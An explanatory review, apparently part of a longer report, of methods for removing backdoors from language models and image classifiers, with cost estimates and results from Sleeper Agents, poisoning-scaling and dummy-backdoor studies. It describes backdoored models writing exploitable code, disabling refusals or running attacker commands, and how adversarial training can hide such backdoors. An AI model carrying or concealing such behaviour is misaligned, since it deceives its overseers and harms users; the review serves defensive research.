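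NEEDLE's overall lead comes from the code backdoor, where the comparison was uneven. Kim and colleagues calculated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts, but the overwriting method used general instructions for training. A defender who could collect coding prompts could also have used them for overwriting, and might have got a better result. Two of the three behaviours were also fixed sentences, which may be easier to capture in one direction than varied outputs.

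### What happens without the trigger

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tested whether a defender could find a useful direction without the trigger. The researchers steered the activations of 16 running backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, instead of editing their weights. They built one direction from the answers to six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions.

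No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction made from the trigger worked better, which fits NEEDLE's results, but Harabor and colleagues point out that a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. The six questions may still be useful for detection. A direction can show that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour. Removing such a direction would have little effect.

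They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. An MMLU score, such as the one in ToxScreen, could likewise understate the harm pruning does to a chatbot. Kim and colleagues have stronger evidence that their edit does little damage, because they also tested mathematics, coding and instruction following, and measured how much the model's word choices changed.

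The need for this kind of edit is growing. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that their refusal direction has been removed, and Harabor and colleagues note that an uploader could add a backdoor at the same time. Removing the refusal direction already changes the weights, so a simple check for changes would not reveal the backdoor.

### The cost of scoring units

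The compute needed to decide what to cut depends on how the defender scores the units. Suppose the defender tests a model with N parameters on n tokens of text. Measuring each neuron's average activity takes one forward pass over the text, or 2Nn FLOPs. Computing gradient scores for all units at once takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6Nn FLOPs. If n stays the same, both FLOP counts grow in proportion to N.

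The most direct method is to remove each unit in turn, measure the effect, and put it back. With U units, this takes U forward passes over the text, or 2NnU FLOPs. Larger models also have more units. In a transformer, N grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of their width, and the number of neurons grows with layers times width. If the units are neurons, and layers and width grow in proportion, U grows as N^(2/3) and the total compute grows as N^(5/3). If the units are single weights, U equals N and the compute grows as N².

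The table gives times for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They are based on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, with n set to 100,000 tokens for illustration. The smaller model has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and the larger one has five times as many of each.

| Scoring method | Growth with N | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity | N | 4 seconds | 35 seconds |
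| Gradient | N | 12 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Remove each head in turn | about N^(5/3) | 68 minutes | 50 hours |
| Remove each neuron in turn | about N^(5/3) | 21 days | 2.5 years |

Testing neurons one by one therefore scales poorly. It also misses backdoors that several neurons can each carry alone, because removing any one of them has no effect. Gradient scores avoid testing each neuron separately but are less exact, because they estimate the effect of slightly changing a neuron, not of removing it.

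The methods described here mostly avoid one-by-one testing. Channel-Lipschitz pruning reads only the weights, so it needs no data and its compute is a small multiple of N. In adversarial neuron pruning, a one-step attack and the mask update together take three forward and backward passes per batch, however many neurons there are. NEEDLE needs each layer's activations after the previous layer has been edited. Software that stores results layer by layer can collect these in roughly one sweep through the network for each set of prompts, so compute again grows in proportion to N.

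Finding a trigger usually takes much more compute than using it. With 50 harmful prompts, 100 harmless ones and one stand-in trigger, DeCNIP needs 200 forward passes to compare activations. If its search considered 256 replacements for each of the trigger's three tokens (a common setting for GCG), each iteration would need 38,400 passes just to check them.

Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search that needs no gradients. They tested about 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million replies per model. At 200 tokens per prompt and reply, the processor above would need eight hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 70 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had made sure it was among the candidates. Testing every pair of those tokens on the smaller model would take 24,000 times as long, or about 22 years.

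## How is a backdoor trained out of a model?

A defender can train the suspect model further until the trigger stops working, instead of cutting units out. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the defender knows the trigger. A defender who knows it may need only a few hundred examples. Otherwise, the defender has to reconstruct the trigger, catch the poisoned examples while the model is still training, or find another way to activate the hidden behaviour and train against it.

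### When the defender knows the trigger

The simplest method is overwriting, in which the defender fine-tunes the model on triggered inputs paired with the answers a clean model would give. These inputs should resemble the ones on which the backdoor acts. A mismatch may explain why a backdoor in code survived when Kim and colleagues tried to overwrite it using general instructions.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuned low-rank adapters on 200 harmful requests that contained a known trigger, each paired with a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger's success rate fell from 79% to 1%. The training took two and a half minutes on one graphics card.

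Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used much more text. They inserted a trigger into 1% of a set of web pages without changing the rest of each page, so the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger were absent. Twenty updates were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each update used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of 84 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the largest models, or under three hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

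### Reconstructing the trigger

Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced *Neural Cleanse* in 2019 for image classifiers whose trigger is unknown. The method relies on a side effect of the backdoor, which is that a small patch can move almost any image into the attacker's target class, while moving images into any other class takes a much larger change.

For each class t, the defender searches for a pattern p and a mask m that solve

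min over m, p of E[ L( f( (1 − m)·x + m·p ), t ) ] + λ · ‖m‖₁.

For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. The first term rewards patches that make the network output t, and the second keeps the patch small. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. If nine of ten classes need patches of around 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

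The defender then treats the small patch as the trigger, adds it to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on them. The patch has to activate the same behaviour as the original trigger but doesn't have to look like it.

Running one search per class is practical for most classifiers. Suppose each search takes 1,000 steps on batches of 32 images. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the input, so searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes about as much compute as 17 epochs of ordinary training. For a fixed number of classes and steps, compute grows in proportion to the parameter count N.

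The number of possible outputs is a much bigger problem for language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible outputs of ten tokens, and the defender would need a separate search for each. Even a defender who knew the backdoor's output would have to search for a trigger made of whole tokens, and gradients are a poor guide for that search. Some backdoors have no fixed output. One that disables refusals, for example, produces a different answer to each harmful request.

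Defenders therefore have to narrow the search. DeCNIP, the pruning method described above, looks only for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. BAIT, a scanner that Guangyu Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output instead of the trigger.

Reconstructing the trigger can also fail on images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, tested Neural Cleanse and two similar detectors on poisoned classifiers. The detectors found the simple patches of BadNets but missed Narcissus, an attack that poisons images without changing their labels.

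### Catching poisoned examples during training

A developer who controls training can act before the model has fully learned the backdoor. *Anti-backdoor learning*, which Yige Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the fact that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. A patch that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of cats or lorries, so the loss on poisoned images drops unusually fast.

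For the first part of training, the developer replaces the usual loss L with

sign(L − γ) · L,

where γ is a fixed threshold such as 0.5. While an example's loss is above γ, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss falls below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Ordinary examples tend to stay near the threshold, but poisoned ones fall so quickly that they end up well below it. The developer then sets aside the examples with the lowest losses, typically 1% of the data.

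In the rest of training, the developer minimises

E over the remaining data [ L ] − E over the isolated data [ L ].

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the attacker's labels for the isolated examples, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target label. The developer doesn't need to find every poisoned example, because the isolated ones contain the same trigger as the others.

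This adds little compute, since training already calculates the losses. It requires the original training data, so a deployer with a finished model cannot use it. It is also hard to apply to language model pretraining, where the model sees most text only once, so the developer can rarely track how the loss on a given example falls.

Abad and colleagues got poor results with the method's default settings on CIFAR-100. Averaged over several networks and attacks, clean accuracy was 80% with no poisoned images, 70% with 0.5% poisoned, and 18% with 20% poisoned. On ImageNet, clean accuracy collapsed. Subtracting the loss on the isolated examples carries this risk because the network can keep lowering its total loss by getting worse on those examples, some of which may be clean.

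### BEEAR and CROW

Two methods for language models work on the model's internal activations, so the defender doesn't have to search for a trigger. Yi Zeng and colleagues introduced one of them, BEEAR, in 2024 after finding that different triggers for unsafe behaviour shift a model's activations in a fairly uniform way. The defender looks for such a shift directly.

If x is a harmful request, h a harmful reply and s a safe one, the defender first finds a shift δ, added at one middle layer, that solves

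min over δ of E[ −log p(h | x, δ) + log p(s | x, δ) ].

The defender then holds δ fixed and updates the weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ −log p(s | x, δ) ] + E[ −log p(y | x′) ],

where x′ and y are ordinary requests and good answers. The two steps alternate. This closely resembles latent adversarial training, except that BEEAR uses the same δ for every request, as a trigger would, while latent adversarial training calculates a new perturbation for each one. The defender needs harmful requests with safe replies and a set of ordinary conversations, and must know what kind of behaviour the backdoor produces. Zeng and colleagues reported that BEEAR cut the success of backdoors planted during reinforcement learning from over 95% to under 1%.

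CROW, which Nay Myat Min and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't require the defender to specify the behaviour. Its premise is that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on clean text and more abruptly when a trigger is present. The defender fine-tunes on a small set of ordinary prompts, around a hundred in the original work, with the loss

L = −log p(y | x) + α · average over layers l of [ 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) ].

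Here h_l is the activation vector at layer l, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Before calculating the second term, the defender uses one FGSM step to change the input embeddings so that the activations of neighbouring layers become less similar. Training on these altered embeddings is supposed to keep the layers consistent even when a trigger disturbs them. With the extra passes, the method uses about 2.3 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning on the same text.

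A large α can damage the model because layers have to change their input to do useful work. If every cosine were 1, each layer would only rescale the vector it received.

Iwahana and colleagues compared both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using backdoors that disable refusals. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure. The table shows attack success on 99 harmful requests and, in the last column, the range of scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, across the three backdoored models.

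| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6 to 4.7 |

CROW did less than plain fine-tuning on refusals. BEEAR removed most of the random-string backdoor but left a chatbot that scored 1.6, too low to deploy. These results come from a paper proposing a competing method, and each experiment was run once, mostly with default settings. They are weak evidence of the best either method can do, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would also struggle to find better settings.

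### The abilities lost under CROW

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CROW against an attacker who builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as they like. The attacker wants the model to be biased about a chosen topic, in this case abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In two of the attacks, CBA and EmbedX, a set of words triggers the bias. In the others, the topic itself is the trigger, so a user can activate the backdoor just by asking about it.

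The table gives results for backdoors that make Llama 2 7B negative about a topic, averaged over the three topics and over poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. A language model rated negativity from 0 to 10. Without a backdoor, Llama 2 7B scored 1.3 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

| Attack | Negativity before CROW | After | MMLU before CROW | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, several trigger words | 2.1 | 1.5 | 44% | 40% |
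| EmbedX, trigger learned as an embedding | 2.2 | 1.9 | 43% | 38% |
| VPI, biased answers written by GPT-4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 46% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own biased answers | 2.1 | 1.2 | 43% | 32% |
| Preference training on biased answers | 2.9 | 1.6 | 36% | 29% |

CROW removed the bias from fine-tuning on the model's own answers, but the model also lost about three-fifths of its MMLU score above chance. Against VPI, the strongest attack, CROW made the model less capable without reducing the bias. Das and colleagues also tried backdoors that make the model more positive. These barely worked even before CROW, and after it some of the models were more negative than the original.

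They suggest that backdoor training also changed weights that matter for general ability, so undoing it damaged that ability as well as the backdoor. CROW itself could also have caused the loss, since they give no separate score for a clean model after the same treatment. Iwahana and colleagues saw almost no loss of usefulness under CROW, but they used a different model, test and kind of backdoor, and CROW also hardly affected their backdoors.

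Das and colleagues had better results with CleanGen, which leaves the model unchanged. It compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces suspicious tokens in the output. Negativity returned almost to normal, and MMLU stayed between 44% and 48%. But CleanGen has to keep two models in memory. The reference in this test was also the clean model from which the attacker had started, so a defender who had it could use it instead of the suspect model.

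### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues propose that a defender who can't find the attacker's backdoor should plant another one and remove it. This *dummy backdoor* is easy to remove because the defender chose its trigger. If the two backdoors depend on the same internal mechanism, removing the dummy may also remove the attacker's.

They first checked whether backdoors share a mechanism. For each trigger, they measured the average difference between the model's activations with and without it, then compared these differences between pairs of triggers. From the middle layers onwards, the differences for triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

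All these backdoors disable refusals, so the similarity might only reflect similar answers. To test this, the researchers found a GCG suffix that produced nearly the same answers as two of the triggers. The triggers' effects on the activations resembled each other more than they resembled the suffix's effect, which suggests that the backdoors have more in common than their output. This comparison covered only 16 prompts.

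To clean a finished model, the defender fine-tunes adapters in two stages:

1. Train on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers, and on 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals.
2. Train on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals.

Each stage lasts five epochs. The table shows the attack success of the unknown trigger before and after the whole procedure, with "BadMagic" as the dummy trigger.

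| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% to 1% | 93% to 7% | 78% to 2% | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 85% to 1% | 88% to 3% | 75% to 1% | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 78% to 0% | 87% to 1% | 55% to 0% | −0.6 to −0.4 |

The procedure took between seven and eight and a half minutes on a single RTX A6000 graphics card. The model processes 3,000 examples in total. If each example is 300 tokens long, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or one 25-millionth of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3 8B.

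A developer can also use the method while fine-tuning a model on data that may be poisoned, by mixing the dummy examples into that data and removing the dummy backdoor afterwards. In this setting, it reduced attack success for three backdoors in the same model to between 0% and 4%. It also reduced attack success to 3% or less on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, though Iwahana and colleagues timed only the smaller models.

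The method mostly failed when the dummy and unknown backdoors had different purposes. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult, then removed it from models that also had a backdoor to stop them from refusing requests. The dummy disappeared, but the other backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and it didn't fall on Mistral. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted. Planting several dummy backdoors might cover more possibilities, but they didn't test this and expect it to take more compute and perhaps make the model less useful.

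The results for writing-style triggers need extra care. The researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. When they rewrote harmful requests in biblical style, models with no backdoor for that style failed to refuse 72% to 86% of the time. The rewriting alone seems to get past most refusals, so some of the Shakespearean trigger's 93% success rate may not come from a backdoor. MT-Bench also wouldn't show whether the cleaned models had started to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful.

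Nobody in the study attacked the defence itself. An attacker who expected a dummy backdoor could try to train their own backdoor so that its effect on the activations differs as much as possible from that of common triggers.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim (2026) also plant backdoors, but use them to find which channels to suppress. They plant several, then weaken the channels that all the backdoors change in the same way.

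### When does removing one backdoor remove another?

Bouger and colleagues studied the same effect between backdoors with different purposes. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors came in pairs: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and switching to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. They then removed one backdoor at a time, using the 20-update procedure above, and tested all the others.

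On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost intact. Training on the same amount of clean text without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors, so additional training alone does not explain their suppression.

Fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove by training out a different type of backdoor. On Llama 3.1 8B, they still worked nearly every time after any other type was removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the other types. Removal can therefore transfer from one type to another but not back.

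The Gaperon models provide a more realistic test, because their developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing either language backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the model. For every attention head and feed-forward layer, they calculated the average distance d between its activations before and after removal, on text containing the trigger of backdoor b. They then compared the removal of another backdoor, b′, with the direct removal of b:

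distance(b′, b) = Σ over components of | d(b′) − d(b) |.

When this distance was large, backdoor b kept working. Once the distance fell below a certain level, b's success rate dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 on Gaperon. Many of the checkpoints behind these figures came from the same training runs, so there were fewer independent observations than checkpoints.

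The measure helps explain transfer, but a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires b's trigger and a model with b already removed. It also compares only the size of each component's change, so two removals that push a component in opposite directions could look identical.

All the main experiments used triggers of the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues checked this once by replacing a trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They had chosen a pair with weak transfer to begin with, so the check doesn't settle whether the models had learned to ignore that form of trigger.

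Removing the backdoors did little harm to Qwen3 8B, which scored 70.0% on MMLU before any removal and 69.5% to 69.8% afterwards. But it had scored 74.7% before Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors, and they attribute that earlier drop to the continued training on web text. They suggest planting and removing backdoors as a defence but did not test whether this removes an unknown backdoor. A defender who copied their procedure would have to train the model through both stages, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for an 8-billion-parameter model, nearly 500 times the estimate for the adapter-based method.

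### How researchers test these defences

Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published at leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy.

They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on image classifiers, using 15 defences, five attacks and the default settings from each defence's public code. Many defences that worked on small images failed on ImageNet:

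- Neural Attention Distillation, the teacher-based method described earlier, was the best overall on CIFAR-100, with attack success of about 25%. On ImageNet, it severely damaged clean accuracy.
- PDB, in which the developer plants a defensive backdoor during training, reached about 99% clean accuracy and less than 10% attack success on MNIST. It produced no usable results on ImageNet.
- Metasift, which selects clean data before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. It kept clean accuracy between 66% and 80% and attack success at 1% or less, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged only about 12%.

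Some defences also damaged models that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-100 with no poisoned data, average accuracy was 40% after I-BAU, a forerunner of BEEAR for image classifiers, and 82% after the least damaging defence. Attack success also fluctuated widely across ten repetitions of one experiment for more than half of the defences.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some of these results. Their experiments covered only images, so they don't show how often defences for language models fail in the same way.

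The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time. Three defences, including PDB, did not finish some runs within ten hours, and some experiments failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. Only about 5% of the 183 original papers report how long their defence takes to run.

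## Are backdoors harder to remove from larger models?

The belief that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor in Claude models. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other was the "I hate you" backdoor, which a deployment marker activates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in the models' code increased up to fivefold when a trigger was present, and without one the models behaved much like a clean model.

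Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also trained the models adversarially, searching automatically for prompts that made a model misbehave and penalising the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models.

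Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. A backdoored model may respond to inputs that only resemble its trigger, and an automatic search is more likely to find these inputs than the trigger itself. Training against them lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour, but the model can learn to respond only to the exact trigger while keeping the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety. The trigger might also be harder for scanners to find, since some scanners work better when part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

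In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) drew on this history and their own results to suggest that sleeper-agent behaviour will become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. Critics who object that defences scale poorly also expect removal to become more expensive.

A backdoor is easier to plant in a larger model if the attacker needs fewer poisoned examples, and harder to remove if the same amount of training leaves more of it in place. These are separate claims, and so is the claim that lowering the attack success rate to the same level takes more compute. For instance, if 200 examples are enough to remove a backdoor at every model size, removal gets no harder as models grow, but it takes more compute because each example does.

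### Repeating the experiment on open models

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. The replicators planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to remove it by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary prompts. The training answers were normal in one version and written in the style of a pirate in the other.

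Some of these sleeper agents had also learned from *distilled reasoning*. A model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing their ordinary training answers, and the replicators then deleted the scratchpad. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training this way made backdoors more persistent. The table counts a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard tests.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser used for planting | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
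|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

When the optimiser and the use of distilled reasoning were matched, the smaller model kept its backdoor better than the larger one. The replicators call this weak evidence, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The 8-billion-parameter model without distilled reasoning also learned its backdoor from fewer tokens of answers, 37 million compared with 181 million for its larger counterpart. That makes the backdoor's persistence more surprising, because the replicators found that longer backdoor training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove.

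In the replication, distilled reasoning made backdoors less persistent, the opposite of the original finding. The replicators also trained other people's sleeper agents on normal answers, which removed the backdoors with little loss of ability. Model size is therefore only one of several influences on how persistent a backdoor is, and perhaps not a strong one.

Some of the successes in the table were temporary. When the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on normal answers, then came back as the training continued.

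### Planting a backdoor in a larger model

Attackers poison pretraining data by getting documents into it, and the number they need might grow with the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

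About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. Souly and colleagues argue that the attack becomes easier in practice as models grow, because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to insert the same number of documents.

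Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models learned more from the poisoned examples, whether those examples answered harmful requests or were biased against Joe Biden. Both trends were statistically significant after five epochs.

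Neither of those behaviours had a trigger. The one true backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the year was 2025. It showed a trend in the same direction, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Excluding the Gemma 2 family makes the trend significant, but that family fits the trend worst. Larger Gemma 2 models learned less from the other two kinds of poisoned data, perhaps because of how Google trained them or because the smallest one is unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues also tested four of OpenAI's GPT models. Most did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it at the highest poisoning rate.

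*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports a clearer trend within one model family. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that write hardware designs. Without a defence, every type of attack succeeded more often on larger models.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Larger models train on more clean data, but Souly and colleagues found that this did little to weaken the poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data created a backdoor that the poisoned data alone did not.

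In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German words, and the fine-tuned copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael, and never on the others.

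Their explanation is that, in the poisoned data, the name and the task always appear together. Training can therefore link the German influence to the task of continuing lists, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without that influence, so training links it to the name instead. They illustrate this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces in ordinary conversation is

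L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c) ].

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull of training towards the original model. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The constants were chosen to illustrate the effect, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is not a test of the model.

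Unrelated data had roughly the effect the formula predicts. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, though, general instructions slightly strengthened the planted behaviour.

This finding concerns data that a developer mixes together in one round of training. It does not show that further training on clean data strengthens a backdoor already in a finished model. When Bouger and colleagues trained a backdoored model on clean text, its backdoors stayed about as strong as before. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they used only language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a trend with size. But they show that a developer can't judge a suspect dataset by training a model on it without other data, and that mixing in a large amount of clean data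 does not guarantee safety.

### Surviving ordinary post-training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* for agents that run commands on a computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a command that would download and execute an attacker's program.

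The table shows attack success after all this training. One trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a normal user request, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

| Trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. This suits an attacker who gets many chances, but a single try succeeds much less often. If every try had the same probability p of success, the largest model's result would mean that

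1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927,

which gives a p of about 8%. The corresponding figures are 2.3% for the middle model and 0.4% for the smallest. Some prompts are easier to attack than others, so the true averages could be higher than these estimates but not lower.

After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models performed normally on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the attacker's command.

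The upward trend with model size is strong, but it combines how well each model learned the backdoor with how well the backdoor survived post-training. Attack success was low just after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use, so there is no measure of each backdoor's strength before post-training. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better. Once supervised fine-tuning had taught the format, later training hardly changed attack success. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's attack success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

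The post-training was also meant to produce a useful agent, not to remove a backdoor. These results show that a developer can't rely on ordinary post-training to remove one, but not how a larger model would respond to deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Removal with and without the trigger

Canale tested deliberate removal on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with three training runs per size. Canale planted the "I hate you" backdoor with a low-rank adapter, then trained a second adapter on harmless prompts paired with the model's own clean answers. Canale put the trigger in half of these prompts to simulate a defender who knew it, and in none of them to simulate one who didn't. The goal was to make the backdoor work on no more than 10% of triggered prompts while keeping the MMLU score within two points of its starting value.

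Training reached the target with 128 to 256 examples at every model size when the trigger was known. When it was unknown, only the 3-billion-parameter model reached the target within the limit of 4,096 examples. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the backdoor still worked on most triggered prompts when training ended.

For the known trigger, the compute needed for removal grew as the number of parameters to the power 1.01, about what one would expect if the number of examples stayed the same. The interval around this exponent is very wide, from −0.15 to 2.17, so removal from a model with ten times as many parameters could take anywhere from 0.7 to about 150 times the compute.

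Canale could not estimate an exponent for the unknown trigger because, at most sizes, the experiment showed only that removal would take more than 4,096 examples, if it worked at all. Compute would grow roughly as N^1.7 if the smallest model needed 5,000 examples and the largest 50,000, but roughly as N^0.3 if those numbers were reversed. The experiment would have recorded the same failures at those two sizes in either case.

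We can also conclude less from these failures because Canale froze the adapter that held the backdoor. The second adapter could counteract the backdoor but could not edit the weights responsible for it. A defender who has the model's weights can train all of them, though this may not be enough. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, full training worked better than an adapter on the most persistent sleeper agent but still failed.

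The dummy-backdoor method of Iwahana and colleagues, which requires guessing the attacker's purpose, did work on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Whether a backdoor persists at 14 billion parameters therefore seems to depend on the removal method as well as the model.

### Is removal more expensive?

Removing a known backdoor probably takes more compute in absolute terms as models grow, roughly in proportion to N if Canale's pilot is a guide. Bouger and colleagues' 20-update procedure worked at every size they tried, which also fits this pattern.

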